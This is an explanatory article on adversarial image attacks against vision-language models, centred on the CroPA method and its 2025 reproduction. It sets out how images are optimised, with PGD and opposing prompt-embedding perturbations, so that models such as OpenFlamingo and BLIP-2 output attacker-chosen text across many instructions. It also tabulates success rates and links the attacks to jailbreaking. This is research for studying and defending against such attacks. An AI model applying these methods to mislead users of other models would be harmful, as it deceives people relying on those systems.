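# Adversarial attacks on vision-language models that use optimised prompt embeddings and survive changes of instruction

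## Prompts, embeddings and adversarial images

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. A user might upload a photograph of a street and ask how many cars are in it, or a chart and ask for a summary. Researchers call the user's text an instruction, a prompt or a query, and the three words mean the same thing here.

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered to change a model's output in a chosen way. The alteration, or image perturbation, usually shifts each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have known for more than a decade that such perturbations can fool image classifiers. A classifier performs one task, but a VLM performs whatever task its instruction sets, and the attacker often cannot control what someone else will ask about the image. An image that forces the answer "unknown"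 to one question may have no effect on the answer to another. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term cross-prompt transferability for the degree to which an altered image keeps its effect under instructions that the attacker did not use to make it.

In several published attacks, the attackers optimise the image's pixels together with vectors in the space where the model represents its instructions. The effect these vectors can have depends on where they enter the model.

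### From pixels and words to vectors

A language model computes with vectors. Software splits an instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model then replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table. An instruction of *n* tokens becomes a sequence of *n* vectors, called its prompt embedding. The table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so typed text can only produce sequences of vectors from this finite set. The vector space is continuous, and almost every point in it corresponds to no token.

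A vision-language model receives an image as a grid of numbers, with a height, a width and three colour channels. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains a common design in which an encoder cuts the grid into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers and maps the list to a vector. Transformer layers then mix information between patches. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder, uses patches 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. With one extra summary vector, the encoder outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

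These vectors do not yet fit a language model, which expects vectors of its own size and kind. The simplest bridge is the one in LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They multiply the image features by a trained matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v),$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and $W$ the matrix. Each column of the result is a visual token with the same dimension as a word embedding. The visual tokens go into the same sequence as the instruction's vectors, and from that point the language model handles both alike: each position can draw on every earlier position, whether that position came from a patch or from a word. In the first stage of training, Liu and colleagues froze everything except $W$, which they liken to training a visual tokenizer for the language model. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, has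 a two-layer network in place of the matrix, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes, and joins the two sequences in the same way.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts a larger module, the Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has 32 learned vectors, confusingly also called queries, which gather information from the encoder's output through attention. The Q-Former thus reduces 257 × 1,024 numbers to 32 × 768, less than a tenth as many. A final linear layer converts the 32 vectors to the language model's dimension, and they then precede the instruction's embeddings.

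*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) keeps the image out of the text sequence. It compresses the image encoder's output to 64 visual tokens and inserts new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of a language model. For each text position, these layers compare a vector from that position with "key" vectors computed from the visual tokens, then use the results to compute a weighted average of the corresponding "value" vectors. A learned gate scales the result. The gate starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the text-only original, and visual information enters as the gate opens during training.

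More recent designs combine these ideas. Qwen (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, describes an open-weight family of models that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token. It also adapts a scheme called DeepStack, adding visual features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which of these entry points determines the answer by recolouring one object at a single entry point. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, changes at the input switched 65–74% of answers about the object, and changes at the later entry points switched none. In the original DeepStack model, changes at the later entry points switched 63% and changes at the input switched 5%. An attacker who alters the picture itself changes the features at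 every entry point, so these figures do not favour or exclude any attack. But they give some reason to doubt that an adversarial image made for one such model will work on another with a very similar architecture.

### How an attacker alters an image

Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer with a target text $T$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$. For image $x$ and instruction $q$, the language-modelling loss is

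$$\mathcal{L}(x, q, T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid x, q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model assigns each target token a high probability, given the image, the instruction and the preceding target tokens. For a target of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If the attacker's changes raise the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33, and a model that always picks the most likely token will produce the target.

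Developers minimise this same quantity when they train a VLM, but they adjust the weights using fixed images and texts, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. An attack that aims for a chosen output is called a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, any departure from the model's original answer will do, so the attacker sets $T$ to that answer and increases the loss.

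To know which way to change each pixel's value, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and computing it requires the model's weights (white-box access). An attacker with only black-box access, such as a customer of a hosted service, cannot compute the gradient and has to either probe the model with many trial images or build the image on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

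The limit on the perturbation usually applies to each colour value separately. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but papers write limits as fractions because most software rescales the values to between 0 and 1. A limit of 16/255 allows a change of at most 16 on the original scale, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum. All the values can change at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. One long-standing explanation of adversarial images is that many tiny shifts, all in a harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output.

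The standard method for finding the shifts is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the gradient, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. This update raises the loss, and a targeted attack changes the plus to a minus.

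In a targeted attack with a limit of 16 and a step of 2, on the 0 to 255 scale, one red value might have started at 120 and reached 135. If the gradient there is −0.03, a brighter red would lower the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it raises the value by 2, to 137. That is 17 above the start, so the projection brings it back to 136. A neighbouring value still at 120, with a gradient of +0.4, moves down to 118. The attacker updates all 150,528 values together, computes a new gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single large step.

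Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small image classifiers and does not necessarily apply to VLMs, where a poorly configured attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compares LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention. Under untargeted PGD at 16/255, LLaVA's accuracy on 500 questions about images fell from 87.4% to 76.8%, and Llama's from 42.8% to 36.2%. Llama's smaller drop is weak evidence that cross-attention protects a model, because Llama already failed most questions before the attack and had fewer correct answers to lose. Meta, its developer, reports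 75.2% for the same model on unaltered images, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompt formatting or image processing lowered its score. Their largest perturbation limit, 255/255, allows the original image to be replaced with any other, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Either many of the questions can be answered without the image or the attack was far from the strongest possible. Fox and colleagues also describe an earlier attack which suggests that cross-attention gives little protection. Perturbations of only 1/255 let the attackers control the captions produced by OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo that also uses cross-attention.

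### Soft prompts

Researchers first optimised vectors in embedding space to adapt language models more efficiently. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so the developer needs a full copy of the model for every task. In 2021 two groups showed that developers could instead freeze the weights and learn a short sequence of vectors.

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, placed a learned prefix before the input and let later tokens attend to it as though it were made of "virtual tokens". The prefix supplies its own activations at every layer of the model. They trained it on the usual log-likelihood of the correct output. With 0.1% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, it performed comparably at turning data tables into text, though somewhat worse at summarising news articles. They preferred vectors to words for two reasons. A vector need not match the embedding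 of any real word, so a sequence of vectors can express everything a typed prompt can and more. Gradient descent can also optimise vectors directly, whereas searching over combinations of words takes a lot of computation.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified the method by learning vectors at the input layer only. If $X$ is the embedded input, $Y$ the correct output and $P$ the learned vectors, their procedure amounts to

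$$\min_{P} \; -\log p(Y \mid [P; X]),$$

where $[P; X]$ means that $P$ stands in front of $X$ and the weights stay fixed. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers, or 4,096 per vector. At that size prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, and even a single learned vector gave strong results. Researchers still refine the technique, as in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026).

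The learned vectors are a soft prompt, whereas a hard prompt consists of real tokens that a user can type. Lester and colleagues looked up the words nearest to their learned vectors. Apart from the category names they had used to initialise some of the vectors, they mostly could not interpret the result.

A VLM's visual tokens are close to being a soft prompt. Li and colleagues call the vectors that BLIP-2 places before the instruction "soft visual prompts", and they describe an earlier system, Frozen, whose image encoder supplied soft prompts directly to a language model. Changing the pixels therefore changes a soft prompt indirectly. The attacker can adjust more numbers than Lester and colleagues did (150,528 against 20,480), but has much less freedom with each and can reach only the vectors that some permitted image produces. The comparison is looser for Flamingo, where the image takes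 up no place in the text sequence. Its visual tokens are more like Li and Liang's prefix, in that the text can attend to them at many layers.

### Who can deliver an optimised vector

"Optimised prompt embedding" can describe attacks that demand very different powers of the attacker.

In the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), Luo and colleagues add a learned vector, called a prompt perturbation, to each instruction's embedding while they optimise the image. They discard the vector before testing, so the finished attack consists only of an image, which the model receives alongside the user's ordinary instruction. An attacker needs white-box access to a suitable model to make the image, but can then deliver it by putting it in front of a user, on a web page or in a message.

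A soft prompt can also be a direct input. Embedding attacks on language models bypass the embedding table and feed arbitrary vectors to the model, which anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do. The attacker has to run the model and is usually also the one who reads the output, so the attack serves to extract forbidden text rather than to deceive someone else. It is not possible on a hosted service that accepts only text and images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* that soft prompts steer a model very effectively, but that an adversary cannot submit an embedding to somebody else's VLM.

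Self-interpreting images reproduce the effect of a soft prompt through pixels. The attacker optimises an image perturbation, under a per-pixel limit, until the visual tokens steer the language model as a soft prompt would. The victim finds the image online and asks a question about it that the attacker does not know in advance. As in CroPA, the attacker only needs to place the image where someone will use it. In a self-interpreting image, the visual tokens still act as a soft prompt when the victim asks the question, whereas CroPA's optimised vectors belong to the text side and are no longer present at that point.

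### Transfer across instructions, images and models

"Transferable" also has several meanings. A cross-prompt test changes the instruction but keeps the altered image and the model fixed. A cross-image test adds a perturbation made for one image to a different image. A cross-model test gives the altered image to a VLM that the attacker did not use to make it. An attack can do well on one of these tests and fail the others.

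Luo and colleagues measured this with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests that meet a study's criterion of success. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the output matched the target text exactly, but an untargeted attack succeeded if the output differed at all from the answer to the clean image, which would seem to include a harmless rewording. The targeted ASR fell to nearly 0 when they changed the picture as well as the instruction. It was also nearly 0 when they transferred attacks between models with very different architectures. It reached about 10% between BLIP-2 and the related model InstructBLIP, which used different language models in these tests.

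Without cross-image transfer, the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for every new picture, which is a nuisance but no real barrier to someone with a few valuable targets. Without cross-model transfer, the attacker needs the weights of the model the victim will use, or of a very similar one. A high cross-prompt score therefore implies a threat mainly to people who use open-weight models or products built on them. Attacks designed for cross-model transfer have done better at it. Fox and colleagues describe a 2023 study whose images misled Google's Bard in 22% of attempts at image description and GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, in 45%.

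## CroPA: training an image against prompts that resist it

Luo and colleagues found that using more instructions while altering an image helps it work under many instructions, but that the benefit is large only up to about ten instructions and almost disappears after that. CroPA, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, uses the same small set of instructions but alters their embeddings during the optimisation to make the target text harder to produce.

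### Single-P and Multi-P

Luo and colleagues compared CroPA with two simpler attacks. In Single-P, the attacker chooses one instruction $q$ and optimises the image perturbation $\delta_v$ for it alone:

$$\min_{\|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, q, T).$$

The condition under "min" limits the change to each colour value to $\epsilon$. Suppose $q$ asks how many cars are in the picture and the target $T$ is "unknown". Some perturbations might produce "unknown" by interfering with counting, and others in a way that would work for any question. Both kinds can reach the same low loss, so minimising it does not favour the more general kind.

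Multi-P adds up the losses for a set of $k$ instructions:

$$\min_{\|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, q_i, T).$$

This sum can be large even when the image works on most of the instructions. If the target has a probability of 0.9 after each of nine instructions and 0.001 after a tenth, the total loss is about 7.9, and the tenth instruction contributes 6.9 of it. Further optimisation steps therefore mostly raise the target's probability after the tenth instruction. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces $T$ with the model's original answer to each instruction and maximises the sum.

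In their conference slides, Luo and colleagues attribute Multi-P's weakness to its use of text prompts. Each typed instruction is one fixed point in embedding space, and a longer list may add little new. For example, their list includes both "Can you see a bus in the image?" and "Can you see a mountain in the image?".

### The min-max objective

Let $e$ be the prompt embedding of an instruction. CroPA adds a prompt perturbation $\delta_t$ of the same shape, with one adjustable number for every number in $e$. An instruction of ten tokens, in a model with 4,096 numbers per token, gives 40,960 of them. For a targeted attack, the objective is

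$$\min_{\delta_v} \max_{\delta_t} \; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, \, e + \delta_t, \, T).$$

The inner part holds the image fixed and searches for the change to the prompt embedding that makes the target text least likely. The outer part searches for the image with the lowest loss under that worst case. Adversarial training has the same structure, but it fits a model's weights to inputs that an attack has made as difficult as possible, while CroPA keeps the weights frozen and optimises the image.

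The prompt perturbation resembles the soft prompts of Lester and colleagues, who placed vectors in front of the input and adjusted them to make the desired output more likely. CroPA instead adds its vectors to the instruction's own vectors and adjusts them to make the desired output less likely.

The prompt perturbation needs to oppose the image perturbation because the finished attack uses only the image. If both perturbations lowered the loss, the image might depend on the prompt perturbation to produce the target output and fail once the attacker removed it. Optimising the image against an opposing prompt perturbation makes it produce the target without that help.

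An untargeted attack reverses the direction in which each perturbation changes the loss. The image perturbation raises the loss on the model's original answer, and the prompt perturbation lowers it, which makes the model more likely to keep that answer.

A toy example, with two numbers in place of an image, shows how an opponent can improve the result. Suppose the model outputs the target text whenever

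$$t \cdot v_1 + 2 v_2 - 0.5 > 0, \qquad \text{with } |v_1| + |v_2| \le 1.$$

Here $t$ describes the instruction, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two ways of changing the image, and the condition on the right is the attacker's budget. Only the effect of $v_1$ depends on the instruction. The margin is the quantity to the left of the ">" sign, and a larger margin counts as a lower loss.

An attacker who trains only at $t = 3$, as in Single-P, gets a margin of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 by putting the whole budget into $v_1$ and 1.5 by putting it into $v_2$, so the attacker picks $v_1$. Under an instruction with $t = 0$, that image has a margin of −0.5 and the attack fails.

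Now suppose an opponent can move $t$ by up to 2 in either direction, to anywhere from 1 to 5. The opponent chooses $t = 1$ against $v_1$, which cuts the margin to 0.5. The margin for $v_2$ stays at 1.5 whatever $t$ the opponent chooses. The attacker therefore picks $v_2$, and the resulting image also works at $t = 0$, which is outside the opponent's range.

A weak opponent doesn't change the attacker's choice. If $t$ can move by only 0.5, the worst case for $v_1$ is $t = 2.5$, where the margin is 2.0. This is still larger than 1.5, so the attacker picks $v_1$ and again fails at $t = 0$. The attacker switches once the opponent can move $t$ by more than 1.

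The same example applies to Multi-P, where the attacker maximises the average margin over several instructions and so picks $v_1$ whenever their average $t$ is above 2. A hundred instructions with $t$ between 2.5 and 3.5 lead to the same image as one such instruction, but two instructions with $t$ at 3 and 0 average 1.5 and lead to $v_2$. The outcome depends on how varied the instructions are, and an opponent can supply some of the variety that the attacker's list lacks.

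### The algorithm

Solving the inner maximisation exactly at every step would be slow, so CroPA alternates small steps on the image and the prompts. The attacker fixes the number of steps $K$, the step sizes $\alpha_1$ for the image and $\alpha_2$ for the prompts, and an update interval $N$. At each step the attacker picks one instruction at random from the set, runs the model on the current image and the current perturbed version of that instruction, and takes a PGD step of size $\alpha_1$ on the image to lower the loss.

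On every $N$th step, the attacker also moves each number in the chosen instruction's embedding by $\alpha_2$ in the direction that raises the loss, so the image changes $N$ times for each change to a prompt. Each instruction has its own prompt perturbation, which changes only when that instruction is randomly chosen on one of these steps.

In the toy example, the attacker would first put the budget into $v_1$, and the opponent would respond by lowering $t$ from 3 to 2.5, then to 2 and 1.5. Once $t$ is below 2, $v_2$ gives the better return, so the attacker shifts the budget from $v_1$ to $v_2$. When $v_1$ reaches zero, the opponent can no longer reduce the margin.

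After $K$ steps, the attacker keeps the image and discards every prompt perturbation. Luo and colleagues tested the image with ordinary text prompts, so their scores measure the effect of the image alone.

Luo and colleagues' pseudo-code differs from this procedure. It computes both gradients at the original instruction, so the perturbed copies change but never affect the image. Run as printed, it would be a version of Multi-P that samples one instruction at a time, and changing $\alpha_2$ or $N$ would not alter the result. This is very probably a misprint, because both perturbations enter the model together in the accompanying text, as the equation requires, and the success rate in the experiments did change with $\alpha_2$ and $N$. A smaller difference is that the pseudo-code starts from the unaltered image and prompt, while the text describes a random start.

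The README for the original code, *CroPA_ICLR24* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024), names the OpenFlamingo checkpoint and the source of the images but does not describe the gradients. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main results and reprinted the same pseudo-code. The replication's README, stored by Ecosyste.ms as *revisting_cropa*, has a version that corrects only the prompt's gradient, computing it at the perturbed embedding. It computes the image's gradient at the original embedding, so the prompt perturbation would still not affect the image.

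The algorithm limits the image perturbation but not the prompt perturbation, so how far a prompt can move depends on the step size and the number of updates. Ecosyste.ms lists the replication's settings as 2,000 steps, with a prompt update every 10 steps and a prompt step size of 0.01. With ten instructions, each prompt gets about 20 of the 200 updates, so each number in its embedding can change by roughly 0.2 at most.

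### How strong the opposition should be

In the toy example, the attacker changes strategy only when the opponent can move $t$ far enough. Luo and colleagues ran a related experiment, but only on CroPA-joint, a variant that updates both the image and the prompt at every iteration. They used ten instructions, kept the image step size at 1/255 and tried five prompt step sizes from 0.000001 to 0.01.

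The success rate improved most slowly with the smallest prompt step. This fits the weak opponent in the toy example, because the attack is close to Multi-P when the prompts barely change. A step of 0.001 gave the best success rate, even though some other settings ended with a lower loss. Around iteration 500 of that run, the loss went up slightly while the success rate rose sharply.

The attacker's loss is a poor guide to success on ordinary prompts, because it is measured against prompts that are becoming harder. It can therefore rise even when the optimisation is working. In the toy example, the attacker who faces only $t = 3$ finishes with a margin of 2.5 and the one who faces a strong opponent finishes with 1.5, but only the second attacker's image works at $t = 0$.

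With the largest step, 0.01, the loss fell for the first hundred iterations but never settled, and the success rate was the lowest of the five. The toy example does not show this failure to converge, because $v_2$ wins whatever the opponent does to $t$. If the opponent could also reduce the coefficient of $v_2$ from 2 to 0.4 while moving $t$ to 0, no image within the budget would win, so the attacker would have no solution to converge to.

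CroPA updates the prompt at intervals because, as Luo and colleagues found, it tolerates larger prompt steps when it takes them less often. The replication's step of 0.01 every ten iterations averages 0.001 per iteration, the value that worked best in the joint variant. The gain from separate intervals was modest. On OpenFlamingo, the standard variant reached an overall ASR of 74% and the joint variant 71%, though the joint variant was slightly better on classification.

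### Results on OpenFlamingo

Luo and colleagues took their photographs from the validation set of MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They attacked the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, limited perturbations to 16/255, and averaged each score over three runs. Multi-P and CroPA used ten instructions during optimisation, except in experiments that varied the number. The target was usually "unknown", because VLMs seldom give it as an answer.

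The CroPA experiments used four kinds of instruction. General questions, such as "How many cars can be seen in the image?", can be asked about any picture. Image-specific questions come from the VQA-v2 dataset, where each question is about a particular photograph. Classification instructions ask for a label, and captioning instructions ask for a title or description. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output was exactly "unknown".

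| ASR on OpenFlamingo, target "unknown" | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Image-specific questions | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Overall | 22% | 62% | 74% |

The overall figure is the average of the four rows. It varied by less than one percentage point between runs, so the random start does not explain the 12-point gap between Multi-P and CroPA. Still, most of CroPA's improvement over Single-P comes from using ten instructions instead of one, which adds 40 points without any prompt perturbation. CroPA adds a further 25 points on general questions and 12 on image-specific ones, but only 6 on classification and 3 on captioning.

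The overall score of 74% combines very different results for questions and captions. OpenFlamingo almost always answers "unknown" when asked a question about the altered photograph, but usually does not when asked for a caption. Exact matching may account for some of the difference, since a caption that contained "unknown" among other words would count as a failure.

CroPA's weak result on captioning is limited to one combination of model and target. Its ASR on captioning rose to 72% when the target was "I am sorry" and to 62% when it was "metaphor". On BLIP-2, it was 84% even with "unknown" as the target, close to the 86% for general questions.

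Luo and colleagues also varied the number of instructions used during optimisation. In the table below, the baseline is Single-P for one instruction and Multi-P for more than one.

| Instructions | OpenFlamingo, baseline | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, baseline | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% | 71% | 86% |
| 50 | 57% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
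| 100 | 60% | 77% | 69% | 92% |

The Multi-P baseline stops improving at ten instructions on both models, while CroPA continues to gain a little. CroPA with five instructions does better than Multi-P with a hundred. But on OpenFlamingo, CroPA with one instruction (44%) does worse than Multi-P with five (56%), so prompt perturbations do not fully replace a varied list. The paper does not say whether the test left out the instructions used during optimisation. If the test included them, both methods' scores for 100 instructions partly reflect success on prompts used in optimisation.

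Extra computation does not explain CroPA's lead. CroPA passed an attack success rate of 60% after about 500 iterations, while Multi-P needed more than 1,000. Single-P barely improved after 300 iterations.

### Other targets and conditions

CroPA also had the highest overall success rate for each of the five other short targets in the main comparison, from 55% for "not sure" to 87% for "metaphor". Luo and colleagues conclude that neither the meaning of the target nor how common it is determines the success rate. One might expect the reverse order, since "not sure" is a natural reply to a question about an image and "metaphor" is not, but six targets are too few to rule out a relationship between these properties and the success rate.

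CroPA's advantage over Multi-P was smaller for some longer targets. CroPA reached 45% and Multi-P 37% for "I cannot answer", and 49% and 47% for a four-word statement of not knowing. For "I need a new phone", CroPA led 79% to 73% overall but trailed on classification and, by one point, on image-specific questions.

Three further targets were single words associated with violence or self-harm, and CroPA's ASR for them ranged from 84% to 90%. Luo and colleagues relate this to jailbreaking, in which an attacker gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The link is loose, since one alarming word does not amount to harmful instructions.

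CroPA's overall ASR on OpenFlamingo rose from 45% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 to 74% at 16/255, but was only 75% at 32/255. At 8/255, Multi-P had a lower overall ASR of 39% but did better than CroPA on classification and captioning.

OpenFlamingo can also take example images before the one in question, which help it recognise the task. Luo and colleagues optimised their images without examples, then tested them with two. CroPA's overall ASR fell from 74% to 70%, and Multi-P's from 62% to 54%. Randomly rotating the altered image before the model received it, as a simple defence, lowered both rates by the same amounts, so both attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

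For untargeted attacks, CroPA's advantage depended more on the number of instructions. It scored 63% against Single-P's 61% with one instruction, and 81% against Multi-P's 68% with a hundred. These figures are weaker evidence of control over the model than the targeted ones, because any change of wording counts as success.

### Other images and other models

CroPA's near-zero ASR on new pictures and dissimilar models is unsurprising, since its objective includes only one photograph and one model. Even between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the detailed results are a little lower than Luo and colleagues' round figure of 10%. Images made on BLIP-2 succeeded on InstructBLIP in 8% of tests, and images made on InstructBLIP succeeded on BLIP-2 in 6%. The corresponding rates for Multi-P were 2% and 4%. Most successes came from classification and captioning, and the success rate on general questions was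 at most 1%.

These limits also affect a defensive use that Luo and colleagues propose. The owner of a photograph could alter it so that a VLM answers "unknown" when a stranger asks for the house number or the gender of the person shown. The protection would hold only against the model used to alter the photograph, or perhaps a closely related one, so a stranger could get around it by asking a different VLM.

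### Does wider coverage explain the result?

Luo and colleagues attribute CroPA's success to its coverage of embedding space. Multi-P trains the image at a limited number of points, one for each instruction, whereas CroPA moves those points and so trains the image against a wider range of prompts. Their main evidence is a pair of plots showing the average token vector of each instruction before and after perturbation, reduced to two dimensions with t-SNE.

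In the first plot, the perturbed prompts hardly overlap with the originals. The second plot compares applying CroPA to one set of instructions with adding another set. The ellipse around the first set and its perturbed versions is larger than the ellipse around the two sets of ordinary instructions.

This is suggestive but weak evidence. t-SNE stretches and compresses the space to keep close neighbours together, so areas and long distances in the plot are unreliable. Averaging also removes word order and any differences between the shifts applied to individual tokens. Distances in the original embedding space would be a better measure, but the paper does not report them.

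Luo and colleagues also looked up the real token closest in direction to each perturbed vector, and in every case it was the token the vector had started from. They take this as support for their explanation, because it means that no typed text can produce the perturbed prompts.

The test rules out that CroPA works by turning its instructions into different ones. The vector for "bus" never became more like "mountain" than "bus", so the optimisation never turned the question about buses into the one about mountains. The test does not show that the perturbations are tiny, however. In a vocabulary of two words with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), moving the first to (1, 0.8) shifts it by 80% of its length, but it still points closer to its own word than to the other.

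But users' questions consist entirely of real tokens, so visiting more points between the words does not by itself explain why the image works on other words. The toy example suggests another explanation. Its opponent never reaches $t = 0$, but it removes the advantage of using $v_1$ and so pushes the attacker towards a change that does not depend on the instruction. The step-size experiment fits this explanation, since success rose along with the loss, and Luo and colleagues compare the effect to training a model on difficult cases.

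The paper does not compare CroPA with random prompt perturbations of the same size, which would help to separate the two explanations. Random perturbations would also spread the prompts over more of the embedding space, but without opposing the image. If they improved the ASR about as much as CroPA does, coverage would be the better explanation, whereas little improvement would point to the opposition.

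## The 2025 reproduction of CroPA

Mittal and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee reran CroPA with the original code and proposed three improvements. According to the README stored on Ecosyste.ms, the study won the best paper award at the 2025 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. The reruns support CroPA's main result, but the evidence for the improvements is weaker than the headline figures suggest, partly because some baseline rows appear to come from other experiments.

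### The four claims

Mittal and colleagues tested whether CroPA works across instructions for various target texts, whether it beats the simpler attacks for any number of instructions, whether its success rate rises with more iterations, and whether it still beats the simpler attacks when the model is first given example images. They ran all four tests on OpenFlamingo. The released code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP crashed until they debugged it, and they could not reach the original team.

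The first test gave an overall ASR of 77% for the target "unknown", against 74% in the original. The other targets also came out close:

| Overall ASR on OpenFlamingo | Multi-P, original | CroPA, original | Multi-P, rerun | CroPA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 62% | 74% | 61% | 77% |
| "I am sorry" | 69% | 83% | 73% | 80% |
| "not sure" | 31% | 55% | 39% | 50% |
| "very good" | 59% | 71% | 62% | 70% |
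| "too late" | 60% | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| "metaphor" | 75% | 87% | 79% | 87% |

CroPA scores highest in every row, but its average lead over Multi-P falls from 14 points to 10. It is hard to say how much of the drop is due to chance, because Mittal and colleagues report no spread between runs. They averaged three runs, but probably did not optimise the images three times. CroPA took over six hours to alter 50 images on a 48 GB graphics card, so three optimisations for each of the six targets would have taken at least 108 hours for CroPA alone. The whole study used about 140 hours.

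CroPA remained weak on captioning. Its ASR was 42% for "unknown", somewhat above the original 34%, and 18% for "too late". For "not sure" it was 0.1%, compared with the 17% Luo and colleagues had found. Mittal and colleagues suggest that abstract phrases are harder targets because they have little visual meaning. But "metaphor" is also abstract, and it reached 58% on captioning and the highest overall score. The suggestion also conflicts with their statement elsewhere that success does not depend on the target's meaning.

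CroPA led throughout the second test, but the README gives the numbers of instructions as 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the test cannot check Luo and colleagues' more surprising finding that Multi-P stops improving after ten. The rerun also doesn't settle whether the test left out the instructions used to make the images. Mittal and colleagues write that their test prompts were distinct, but then refer the reader to the list of target texts.

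In the third test, the overall success rate rose with more iterations, as in the original study, but the rates on individual tasks were unstable, even with the original code and settings. Mittal and colleagues still count the claim as reproduced, which is fair for the overall rate. But an attacker interested only in captions could not assume that more iterations would produce a more effective image.

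Example images reduced the attack success rate (ASR) more than in Luo and colleagues' original test. With two example images, CroPA's overall ASR fell from 77% to 66% and Multi-P's from 61% to 57%, so CroPA's lead shrank from 16 points to 9. In the original test, the lead had grown from 12 points to 16. Most of CroPA's loss was on captioning, where its ASR fell from 42% to 3%.

The settings in the paper's appendix also bear on how CroPA works. The README's settings imply 200 prompt updates per run, but the appendix gives one update every 30 iterations and, for at least two of the later experiments, stops them at iteration 300. That leaves ten updates in a run of 1,701 iterations. If the appendix is right, the prompts are optimised against the image only for about the first sixth of the run and then stay fixed. CroPA's advantage would then require only a short period of opposing updates, or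 perhaps just prompts that have been moved from their starting values.

### Starting from a picture of the target

CroPA ordinarily starts from random noise. Mittal and colleagues instead gave the target text to Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, and used the resulting picture $x_T$ to choose a starting perturbation:

$$\delta_0 = \arg\min_{\|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \| g(x + \delta_v) - g(x_T) \|_2^2 .$$

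Here $g$ is a vision encoder. The altered photograph still looks like the original to a person, but its features move towards those of the generated picture. This step adds 20 to 25 seconds per image before the usual CroPA optimisation begins. According to the README, the success rate peaks at about 1,600 steps, compared with 2,000 when starting from random noise.

Mittal and colleagues report gains of 6 to 15 points on BLIP-2:

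| Overall ASR, labelled BLIP-2 | CroPA | CroPA with new start | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry" | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| "unknown" | 77% | 90% | 13 |
| "bomb" | 84% | 93% | 8 |
| "too late" | 85% | 93% | 8 |
| "very good" | 82% | 88% | 6 |

The CroPA and Multi-P results for "I am sorry" and "unknown" are identical, to four decimal places on every task, to the OpenFlamingo results from the first test. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same figures, so the comparison for these targets is probably between BLIP-2 with the new start and OpenFlamingo without it. These two targets also show the largest gains.

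That leaves three targets with a usable comparison. The gain on these appears to be 6 to 8 points, which is still useful for so little extra computation.

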